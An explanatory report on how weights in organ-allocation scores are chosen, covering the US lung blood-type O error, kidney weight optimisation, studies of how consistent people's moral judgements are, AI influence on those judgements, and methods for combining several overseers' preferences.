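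The new approach, continuous distribution, gives each patient a composite allocation score and offers organs in order of score. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) lists the weights for lungs.

| Goal | What earns points | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Low expected survival over a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | High expected survival over five years | 25 |
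| Biology | Blood type, antibodies and height that make matching hard | 5 each |
| Access | Being under 18 | 20 |
| Access | Having once donated an organ | 5 |
| Efficiency | Easier travel and a nearby donor | 5 each |

A rating scale converts each fact about the patient into a number, usually between 0 and 1. These ratings are the features, the maximum points are the objective weights, and the score is the weighted sum. For example, a patient with an urgency rating of 0.4 gets 10 of the 25 possible points for urgency.

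### Turning importance into weights

OPTN's committees used the analytic hierarchy process to find out how much each attribute should count. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance).

Suppose a participant rates medical urgency 3 against a long wait, a long wait 3 against living near the donor hospital, and urgency 5 against living nearby. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals, and each factor rates 1 against itself. These ratings form a table with one row per factor. One standard way to get a factor's weight is to take the geometric mean of its row, which is the cube root of the product of its three numbers, and divide it by the sum of the three means.

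| | Urgency | Long wait | Nearby | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Long wait | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Nearby | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

These answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is three times as important as a long wait, and a long wait is three times as important as living nearby, the last rating should have been 9. The method smooths over the difference. With a 9, the weights would have been 69%, 23% and 8%.

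*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports how 431 people compared eight attributes of kidney patients, which make 28 pairs. The exercise was open to anyone, but 65% of participants worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients or their relatives, and about 1% came from the general public.

The overall preferences fit a single order:

1. patients who urgently need a kidney because they cannot get dialysis
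2. patients who are biologically very hard to match
3. children and past living donors, with opinion split between the two
4. patients likely to benefit from the kidney for longest
5. patients who have waited 10 to 15 years
6. patients who need a kidney after a liver transplant
7. patients who live near the donor hospital.

The committee then chose weights to simulate. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) describes one scenario that used weights close to those from the exercise and others that tested extremes. One of the extreme scenarios raised the weight on outcomes after transplant from 10% to 40%, and another raised the weight on proximity from 10% to 30%. The committee treated the exercise as a guide and did not adopt its weights directly.

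This caution seems wise. When the committee discussed the results (OPTN, 2022), the chair noticed that patients and the public had put less weight on medical urgency than other groups had, and the vice chair wondered whether they had misunderstood the term. Another member pointed out that the low priority for nearby patients conflicted with complaints the committee had received about inefficient placement.

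Some participants also questioned in their comments whether one weight per attribute was enough. Several wanted proximity to count more for lower-quality kidneys, which are more likely to be harmed by a long journey. The kidney design can do this because it multiplies each weight by a modifier that depends on the donor.

The organisers avoided one common fault of importance questions by telling participants to imagine two otherwise identical patients at the extremes of the two attributes. A few days in, they clarified that the alternative to a nearby patient was one who needed a very long flight. But a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any decision. Choosing an urgent patient over one who has waited ten years shows that urgency should earn more points, but doesn't show that it should earn three times as many. The organisers also didn't ask how points should rise between the extremes, which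 turned out to be crucial for lungs.

### Why type O patients lost priority

Patients of every blood type can receive type O lungs, but type O patients can generally receive only those. The old rules generally offered lungs first to patients with the same blood type as the donor, which protected type O patients from competition with patients of other blood types. Continuous distribution dropped that rule and gave extra points to patients with fewer compatible donors.

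The rating scale for these points was very steep. If x is the proportion of donors whose blood type is incompatible with the patient, Swanner's figures correspond to

rating = (100^x − 1) / 99.

A patient who could accept almost no donors would get a rating close to 1. But half of all donors are compatible with a type O patient, so x is about 0.5 and the rating is only 0.091. Multiplying this by the published weight of 5 gives only 0.455 points, the most any patient could get for blood type.

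Suppose type O lungs become available, and a type O patient has 30 points from everything except blood type, while a type A patient has 32. Blood type adds 0.455 points for the type O patient and 0.0455 for the type A patient, so their totals are 30.46 and 32.05, and the type A patient gets the offer. That patient could also have accepted type A lungs, but the type O patient could not.

The lung committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it. Simulations in 2021 had predicted that transplant rates for type O patients would rise under every version of the new system, and the committee thought more points might give these patients an unfair advantage. The simulations, run by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which supplies OPTN with statistics, contained a basic error. They allowed simulated patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type,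 so many of the extra transplants predicted for type O patients could never have happened.

OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* confirms that the real allocation system screened out incompatible lungs. The planner's search and arithmetic therefore worked correctly. The mistake was in the model of the world that the committee used to choose the weights.

### How the problem came to light

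The committee had decided in advance to monitor the number of transplants by blood type. In July 2023 it received figures for the first three months.

| | Three months before | First three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants to type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O patients' share of all lung transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

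Transplants increased for every other blood type, while type O patients remained about half of those waiting. Type O patients were no more urgent than others when they joined the list, but they were more urgent by the time they got a transplant. The registry's staff looked into why the results differed from the simulations and found the error.

Reviewing single decisions would probably not have exposed the problem. An overseer who checked the offer to the type A patient would have seen compatible lungs go to the person with the higher score. The problem becomes visible only when someone adds up hundreds of offers by blood type. A random audit of individual offers would probably have missed it too, unless the auditor also kept a tally. Transplant programmes did report growing queues of type O patients, but they were also observing a group rather than single decisions.

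The monitoring worked because the committee had chosen to count more than total transplants and deaths on the waiting list. Those totals alone would have made the new system look like a success. *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (Chicago Tribune, 2024) reports that OPTN's six-month review highlighted an 11.2% increase in lung transplants and fewer deaths on the list. It also describes a letter in which leading transplant surgeons complained that the review had buried the error in the middle of the document.

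### Changing the scale instead of the weight

Correcting the simulation did not show what the new points should be, so the committee compared alternatives using an older version of the simulator that researchers associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had repaired. Raising the weight on blood type generally worked less well than keeping it at 5 and changing the rating scale, because it did more harm to overall survival on the waiting list.

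The committee's leaders reviewed 11 scales and passed on six. Two of these set type O patients' points by the urgency points that recent recipients had at transplant. The committee worried that these numbers would soon be out of date and that it would keep "chasing" solutions. It preferred scales based on the proportion of incompatible donors, which changes more slowly.

| Blood type | Original points | New points |
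|---|---|---|
| O | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

The new scale gives type O the full 5 points and uses a gentler curve for the other blood types. A straight line would have given types A and B more points, but the committee's analysis estimated that the median distance between donor and transplant hospitals would then be 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 with the curve.

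The official weight on blood type never changed, but in practice being type O became worth 11 times as many points. In the earlier example, the type O patient would now win 35 to 32.30. The table of weights alone shows neither the original problem nor its correction.

The new points took effect on 27 September 2023, after a two-week public comment period. In the next three months, lung-only transplants to type O patients rose by 11.6%, according to OPTN. The median distance from donor to transplant hospital also rose, from 379 to 417 nautical miles.

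### What the correction achieved

In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) compared two periods of about six and a half months each, one before the correction and one after. They studied 2,803 adults on the waiting list in the first period and 2,759 in the second, with 938 people in both groups. Because patients were not randomly assigned to the two policies, Lyden and colleagues adjusted for urgency, expected survival after transplant, blood type, height, antibodies and, for transplant rates, the hospital.

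Before the correction, type O patients received transplants at 40% of the rate of comparable type A patients. Afterwards, their rate was 52% of the type A rate from before the correction, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%). No other blood type's rate changed significantly. Type O patients still had the lowest rate, but the score was not meant to equalise transplant rates across blood types completely, since it also has to account for urgency and survival.

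Lyden and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the new points had applied from the start. They kept the total number of transplants fixed, because the policy does not create more lungs.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths or removals for worsening health |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | About 0 | About 0 |

The predicted total of deaths and removals was almost identical under both policies, at 104.5 and 104.6. The correction therefore seems to have changed who received lungs without saving lives overall. There is a strong fairness argument for it, because type O patients can accept only type O lungs and had been losing them to patients who could also accept lungs from other donors. But a planner that counted only deaths would have had almost no reason to prefer the new points.

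The correction also narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients, although nobody had changed the points for height. Before the correction, a patient 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 1.65 times that of a patient 160 cm tall, and afterwards the ratio was 1.42. Changing one part of a composite score changes how often every other part decides the outcome, and Lyden and colleagues warn that the effects can be counterintuitive.

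These results are observational, so other changes during the year may have contributed. For example, more type O lungs became available from February 2024, but an analysis of only the first four months of each period gave similar results. The study also came from the registry that had run the faulty simulations, so an independent check would be useful.

### How many transplants did type O patients lose?

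Estimates of the shortfall differ widely. The *Chicago Tribune* reports that OPTN put it at roughly 35 transplants in the first three months. A team at the University of Colorado calculated that type O patients probably received 138 fewer transplants because of the error. Lyden and colleagues' figure is 57.8 over about six and a half months.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from using different baselines. OPTN's six-month review found that type O transplants fell by 45, from 646 to 601. But lung transplants as a whole rose by 11.2%. If type O patients had shared equally in that increase, they would have received about 718 transplants, 117 more than they did. Lyden and colleagues compared the original points with the corrected ones rather than with the old system.

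OPTN told the newspaper that nobody could accurately predict how many patients would have received a transplant or survived under another policy. That is a fair reason not to give a single exact number, but a less convincing reason to give no range, since much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of comparison, which OPTN could have explained. OPTN also declined to publish its analysis of how the error happened, saying that confidentiality encourages candour.

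### Exceptions for individual patients

During this period, hospitals that disagreed with a patient's score could ask a national Lung Review Board for an exception, which raises that patient's points and leaves everyone else's unchanged. In this report's terms, an exception is an overseer's correction that changes a decision without changing the weights.

By 15 August 2023, 16 patients had approved exceptions to their biology points, which cover blood type, antibodies and height. Lyden and colleagues note that hospitals used exceptions disproportionately for type O patients, especially before the correction. They did not adjust for this, so the score may have disadvantaged type O patients more than the transplant rates suggest.

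Exceptions can therefore help some patients while partly hiding a fault that affects many others. They also help only those whose hospitals apply. If the board had counted requests by blood type, a cluster from type O patients might have been an early warning, although 16 approvals in five months would have been little evidence.

According to OPTN's notice *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), the system withdrew pending exception requests when the general rule changed, because they relied on outdated points. Approved exceptions stayed in place, but a patient whose newly calculated score was higher got that score instead. This prevented patients from being compensated twice for the same disadvantage.

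### Choosing weights by their results

In the analytic hierarchy process, people first say how much each attribute matters, and the results of those weights are worked out afterwards. The kidney committee later worked in the opposite direction, by stating the results it wanted and having a program search for weights that would produce them. Papalexopoulos et al., in *Reshaping Organ Allocation Policy*, had already used simulation and optimisation in a similar way to explore trade-offs for lungs.

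*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool for kidneys. Its new algorithm simulates one year of allocation in about 15 seconds, down from more than six hours. Simulating a thousand policies on one machine now takes about four hours instead of at least 250 days. Committee members could explore the results and run their own optimisations on an interactive website.

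The committee's goals included minimising deaths on the waiting list, transplant failures within a year, and differences in transplant rates by blood type, race, sex and location. It also set limits, requiring, for example, that children receive no fewer transplants than under current policy. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) gives four of the resulting policies, which differ in how far kidneys may travel and how many must go to the 20% of patients with the best expected survival.

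| Policy | Median travel distance, compared with current policy | Transplants to patients with the best expected survival | Weight on tissue matching | Weight on expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | No increase | No decrease | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| B2 | Up to 10% more | No decrease | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| C2 | Up to 10% more | Up to 3% fewer | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| D2 | Up to 25% more | Up to 3% fewer | 0.030 | 0.042 |

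All four policies put a weight of 0.400 on antibodies that make a patient hard to match, but only 0.096 on medical urgency. This reverses the order from the 2022 exercise, in which urgency came first. These weights are hard to read as the relative importance of each attribute, although OPTN's *Continuous distribution of kidneys pancreata request for feedback* describes weights that way. The antibody scale is so steep that only the hardest-to-match patients get close to the full 0.400, and they need a large bonus because suitable kidneys are so rare. The committee could have chosen these weights just to get those patients enough transplants, without believing that antibodies matter four times as much as urgency.

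I think this is a better question to put to a committee, because its members can judge whether a result is acceptable more easily than they can judge a number like 0.096. In the kidney project, simulation also revealed problems before any patient was affected. The first antibody scale reduced access for the hardest-to-match patients in every scenario, so the committee replaced it. The committee also dropped a plan to match kidneys and patients more closely by expected survival, because it lowered simulated transplant rates for people aged 35 to 50.

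But optimisation makes the simulator even more important, and the lung episode showed what a faulty one can do. Pivo and colleagues made the existing kidney model faster without changing its assumptions. The registry later tested nine ways of modelling which kidneys hospitals accept and which go unused, comparing each with historical records. One reproduced the main patterns, but none could reliably predict how long kidneys would spend in cold storage.

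Historical records may also be a poor guide because people adapt to new rules. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that organ allocation is a game among hospitals, procurement organisations, doctors and patients, who all respond strategically to policy. One participant in the kidney exercise opposed using medical urgency for this reason, calling it "very prone to gaming".

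### Why the kidney project stopped

In September 2023, OPTN's board told the kidney committee to reduce the number of unused kidneys and the number allocated out of sequence. Out-of-sequence allocation happens when a procurement organisation skips patients on the ranked list, often to place a kidney before it deteriorates. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that this happened to 4,595 kidneys in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. The median list position at which skipping began fell from 393 to 28.

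Better weights alone cannot solve this problem, because even a carefully chosen score has little effect on who gets a kidney if the organisation placing it stops following the list after 28 offers.

The committee paused continuous distribution for kidneys in July 2025. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that the pause was still in place in November and describes work on a separate pathway for quickly allocating hard-to-place kidneys. The national system had spent years collecting judgements, choosing scales and optimising weights for kidneys, but had not used the resulting score to allocate any.

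### Learning only how to break ties

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took a more modest approach to a different kidney problem in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, a patient has a willing donor who is not a match, and an algorithm looks for pairs who can swap donors. The usual objective is to arrange as many transplants as possible, but several solutions may achieve the same number. The project used ordinary people's judgements to choose among them.

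Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people recruited online to name attributes that a kidney policy morally ought or ought not to consider. Age was the most common suggestion, with 80 people saying it ought to be considered and 10 saying it ought not, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour came next, then general health. They turned these into three contrasts: age 30 versus 70, one alcoholic drink a month versus five a day before diagnosis, and no other major illness versus skin cancer in remission.

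The contrasts combine to give eight types of patient, which form 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney, giving 8,092 judgements. Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these choices to get a score for each type of patient.

| Patient | Learned score | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
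| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks heavily, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The first patient's score is over four times the second's, which means that people would choose the first about 81% of the time. It doesn't mean that saving the first is worth as much as saving four of the second. Nobody had answered a question about different numbers of patients. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties:

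1. The algorithm finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney.
2. It keeps only the solutions that reach that number.
3. Among these, it picks the one with the highest total score.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary algorithm and the new one both matched about 62% of pairs overall. The ordinary one treated all eight patient types alike, while the new one matched the most favoured patients nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference fell on pairs who were already hard to match because the patient had type O blood, the donor had type AB, or both. For these patients, how the algorithm broke ties had a large effect on their chances of a match.

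Freedman and colleagues then replaced the learned scores with the evenly spaced ones in the table, which keep the same order, and the matches hardly changed. For breaking ties, it was apparently enough to know whom people would put first. In the lung score, the size of the blood-type points also matters, because they are weighed against points for urgency and survival. Type O patients had the most blood-type points both before and after the correction, which raised their points from 0.455 to 5 without changing the order of the blood types.

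The exchange study was a proof of concept, and Freedman and colleagues advise against using its weights on real patients. They would want doctors, patients and donors to take part, and experts to explain matters such as the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission. Each participant also answered each question only once, so the ranking of eight patients does not show whether they would choose the same way on another day.

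## Do people judge hard cases consistently, and do they agree?

Methods for learning weights treat a judgement as evidence of what the overseer wants. That evidence is weaker if the same overseer would have given the opposite answer on another day. Two studies of kidney decisions measured how often this happens by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly.

### Asking the same question again

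Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for another, but the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

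In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. Participants were almost evenly split between them.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice, so it can't fall below 50%. These are the results for the larger experiment.

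| Pair | Answers that favoured the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | Over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial pair 2 (described above) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers on controversial pairs at around 10–18%, although their averages for the pairs that actually divided people run from 10% to 14%. Even at 14%, someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers on any two occasions 24% of the time. Consistency also varied widely between people. Some split their answers to a controversial pair about evenly, while five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six repeated pairs.

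Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the reversals. After each choice in the larger experiment, participants had to confirm it or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For controversial pair 2, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients wasn't enough to explain the reversals either, since the patients in one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features and the pair still had a stability of 99.0%.

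The researchers estimated each participant's weights from all of that person's answers, then used them to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores. On controversial pairs, participants whose weights scored the two patients closer together changed their answers more often (the rank correlation between gap and stability was 0.54).

### Do the weights change too?

Showing people the same pair twice reveals whether their answers change, but not whether their underlying priorities do. Boerstler and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

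This comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly, so even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error reached only 88.6%. The models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, so this problem affected them less. Still, real people scored well below the simulated ones, so either their priorities or their answers varied from day to day.

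Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the study. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. The patients now had eight features, including child dependents, drinking and past violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

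The researchers also fitted weights to each session. Weights from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). To find out which participants were changing, the researchers split them at the median by how stable their answers were and by how stable their weights were.

| Answers | Weights | People | How their choices developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important |
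| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but started out using more features |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

The unstable participants were harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the last group in the table than for the first. A language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the individual networks for all four groups. In three of four comparisons, errors for the last group also became more frequent as the number of questions between the training data and the test increased.

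Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict an answer that varies at random. Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients. Doctors, or an overseer who is affected by the result, might answer more consistently.

### A change of mind or noise?

An overseer may object to long waits more strongly after visiting a village and seeing what a 30-hour wait involves. They may also object more strongly on a Friday afternoon because they are tired and look only at the longest wait. Keswani and colleagues argue that a learning program should follow the first kind of change, which they call "legitimate", and ignore changes caused by fatigue, lapses of attention or other morally arbitrary factors.

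Choices alone can't distinguish between the two. Suppose the clinic's overseer compares plans A and B once a week for four weeks and answers B, B, A, A. Their trade-off ratio may have fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, or it may have stayed at 0.2, where A and B tie, and they were picking at random. More answers would help show whether the ratio really changed, but even a long run of As would not show whether the overseer had thought the matter through or had stopped reading the column of waiting times.

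The participants who came to rely on one feature illustrate this ambiguity. They may have simplified their choices because they were tired, or they may have started with vague views and worked out, over hundreds of choices, what they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues think the earlier answers deserve more trust if participants were tired, and the later ones if participants were working out their views, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

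The program should give recent answers more influence if the overseer really changed their mind, but it should weight all the answers equally if they were just noisy, since discarding the early ones would waste half the evidence. Equal weighting after a real change from 0.3 to 0.1 could produce a ratio near 0.2, which the overseer held in none of the four weeks. Longer-term changes in values make the choice even harder.

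### Edge cases get the least stable answers

Weight-learning methods need answers to close choices, which people are most likely to reverse. Boerstler and colleagues describe this as a problem with the decision boundary, the set of cases where a person's preference switches from one option to the other. Easy cases lie far from the boundary and are of little use in locating it.

The choice between A and B is much closer. With w1 and β both set to 1 in the logistic model, an overseer with a ratio of 0.25 would pick B only 73% of the time. An overseer with a ratio of 0.1 would usually pick A, so the question helps distinguish them, but the first overseer would also pick A more than a quarter of the time, wrongly suggesting the lower ratio.

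A designer who changes the weights after every objection is therefore reacting to the overseer's least reliable judgements. But not every edge case is close for the overseer. An overseer with a ratio of 1 would reject plan A every time, and a designer can act on that objection with much more confidence.

### Getting more from unsteady answers

The simplest way to deal with inconsistent answers is to ask again. If an overseer picks B over A 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will favour B 95% of the time. If the overseer picks B only 60% of the time, three answers raise this to just 65%, so repetition helps less when the choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. They consider a single session adequate when preferences are probably clear or when 80–90% stability is good enough.

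A learning program can also use the inconsistency. The logistic model assumes that people reverse themselves more often on close choices, as these participants did. If β is 1, someone who picks B over A 86% of the time has a ratio of about 0.29. A perfectly consistent overseer's choices would show only that the ratio is above 0.2. The estimate requires a known β and a ratio that stays fixed. When the ratio changed between answers in the simulations described earlier, active question selection usually lost its advantage.

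Another option is to let people answer "undecided". Forcing a choice between two nearly equal plans produces a verdict that looks as firm as any other. Answering "undecided" between A and B may give more exact information. If it means the two scores are within one point of each other, the ratio must lie between 0.15 and 0.25. But "undecided" can also mean that the overseer needs more facts, so the program should ask which is meant. Boerstler and colleagues add that the choice can matter to patients even when the person deciding is indifferent. A clinic that accepts either plan in a tie still needs a fair way to choose between them.

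None of these measures shows why an answer changed. For that, someone has to ask for reasons.

### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Participants discussed which facts about a patient should count and then talked through three choices between patients. Two of these choices were controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' experiment, and the interviewees also split on them, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

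Many participants said they were weighing features, and some did add up points for each patient. When the interviewers asked about the weights, people could say which features mattered more but could not give precise numbers. Their explanations also departed from a weighted sum in several ways:

- **Thresholds:** Ten of the 20 applied a cut-off or otherwise transformed a feature. One treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, because a child's loss of a parent is enormous whether there are one or two children. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, when they thought the danger of staying on dialysis became serious.
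- **Small differences:** Several ignored a feature if the patients were close on it. One participant looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were similar.
- **Interactions:** Two thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects.
- **Responsibility and fairness:** Some wanted to give lower priority to patients whose past behaviour had contributed to their illness, while others thought this unfair. Some would use non-medical facts only to break ties.

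A person can apply a rule consistently and still give answers that no set of weights can fit. Suppose the clinic's overseer prefers the plan that sees more patients, but picks the one with the shorter wait if the difference is fewer than eight patients. Plans A, B and C see 100, 96 and 90 patients, with longest waits of 30, 10 and 2 hours. The overseer prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair differs by fewer than eight patients. But A sees ten more patients than C, so the overseer prefers A to C. No score can reproduce these circular preferences, whatever its weights or features, because a score that ranks C above B and B above A must also rank C above A. A program that learns weights would therefore treat at least one of the three answers as a mistake, even if the overseer gave the same answers every day.

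In the interviews, four of the 20 participants also revised an earlier opinion about which features were relevant, for reasons they could state. One had said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. This looks like a considered change, but a program could not infer that from the choices alone. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some said that more information might change their answer.

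Asking people for their reasons also has limits. In their repeated-session study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers named more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

The sample of 20 shows that these ways of reasoning exist but is too small to show how common they are. A weighted sum may predict most of a person's choices without matching their reasoning. In Boerstler and colleagues' experiments, a more flexible model that could represent thresholds predicted around 90% of participants' answers, which leaves limited room for improvement given how often people contradict themselves.

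### When overseers see the machine's opinion

An overseer usually knows which plan the planner prefers. This may influence the judgement that the program is supposed to learn from.

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested a related kind of influence. They told participants that an AI had worked out what they cared about in kidney decisions, but had assigned the statements at random. Participants then chose between patients who would live longer and patients with more dependents.

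The statement had no detectable effect in an initial study of 91 people, who had already made ten choices before seeing it. In a second study, 322 people saw the statement before making any choices. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured the patient with the longer life expectancy in 56% of choices on average, compared with 45% among people told nothing. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no clear effect.

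The third study, with 369 people, compared the AI with "expert psychologists".

| What participants were told | Choices that favoured the longer-lived patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| An AI found that they care more about life expectancy | 45% |
| Psychologists found that they care more about life expectancy | 60% |
| An AI found that they care more about dependents | 42% |
| Psychologists found that they care more about dependents | 42% |

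Only the psychologists' statement about life expectancy made a significant difference. So the evidence that false feedback from an AI changes moral choices was weak in 2020, and the effect appeared in only one direction.

Later experiments used actual advice and found larger effects. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked people whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced their answers even without an argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people faced moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did.

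The influence can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their views and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise it had been instructed to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

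None of these experiments tested a planner that only displays its preferred plan, which is probably less persuasive than a chatbot instructed to change someone's mind. But even a small influence would be a problem for learning weights, because it makes the evidence circular. If overseers approve a plan partly because the planner chose it, their approval makes the existing weights look better than they are.

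The clinic can reduce the risk by showing A and B in random order and revealing the planner's choice only after the overseer has answered. It should also be careful about telling overseers what it has learned about them. A message such as "you seem to care most about waiting times" may be a sensible way to check the weights, but it closely resembles the statements that Chan and colleagues made up.

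### Combining several people's judgements

Even perfectly consistent overseers may disagree with each other. The clinic can make only one plan, so it needs a rule for combining their views.

One approach is to learn each person's weights and take the average. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, used about 18 million choices made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In principle, a car could use the averaged weights to score its options in a new emergency without asking anyone. Noothigattu and colleagues could not check whether the car's choices would match how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the same options, because nobody had held such a vote.

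Another approach is to combine the learned models' rankings by a voting rule. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) mentions the WeBuildAI project, which helped people involved with a non-profit build models of their own preferences for allocating food donations. The project combined the models' rankings with a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each model ranks it. With three options, a model's first choice gets two points and its second choice gets one.

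The outcome can depend on the method. Suppose two of the clinic's overseers have a ratio of 0.1 and a third has a ratio of 3. The first two rank the plans A, B, C, and the third ranks them C, B, A.

| Method | Resulting ratio | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three ratios | 1.07 | C |
| Scale each person's weights to length 1, then average | 0.50 | B |
| Take the median ratio | 0.1 | A |
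| Borda count | None | A |
| Use the weights of one overseer picked at random | 0.1 or 3 | A two times in three, otherwise C |

A simple average lets the third overseer impose the plan that both colleagues like least, because a ratio of 3 is much larger than 0.1. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length limits this, but the lengths depend on the units. If the clinic recorded waits in minutes, the scaled average would also choose C, although nobody's preferences had changed.

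### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer and colleagues show that averaging overseers' weights gives a 30% minority its way in less than 30% of disputes, even when everyone is honest and the weights have equal length.

The model divides people into a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights form a vector, and only its direction affects decisions. The angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, groups whose vectors are φ degrees apart disagree on φ/180 of all choices.

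The averaged arrow lies between the two, at some angle δ from the majority's. The minority then wins δ/φ of the disputes. If α is the minority's share of the population, basic trigonometry gives

tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

For a minority of 30%, the results are as follows.

| Angle between the groups | Choices they dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
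| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

Averaging people's weights hurts the minority most when it disagrees most with the majority. If the two groups' weight vectors point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mainly cancel part of the majority's and hardly change the direction of the average.

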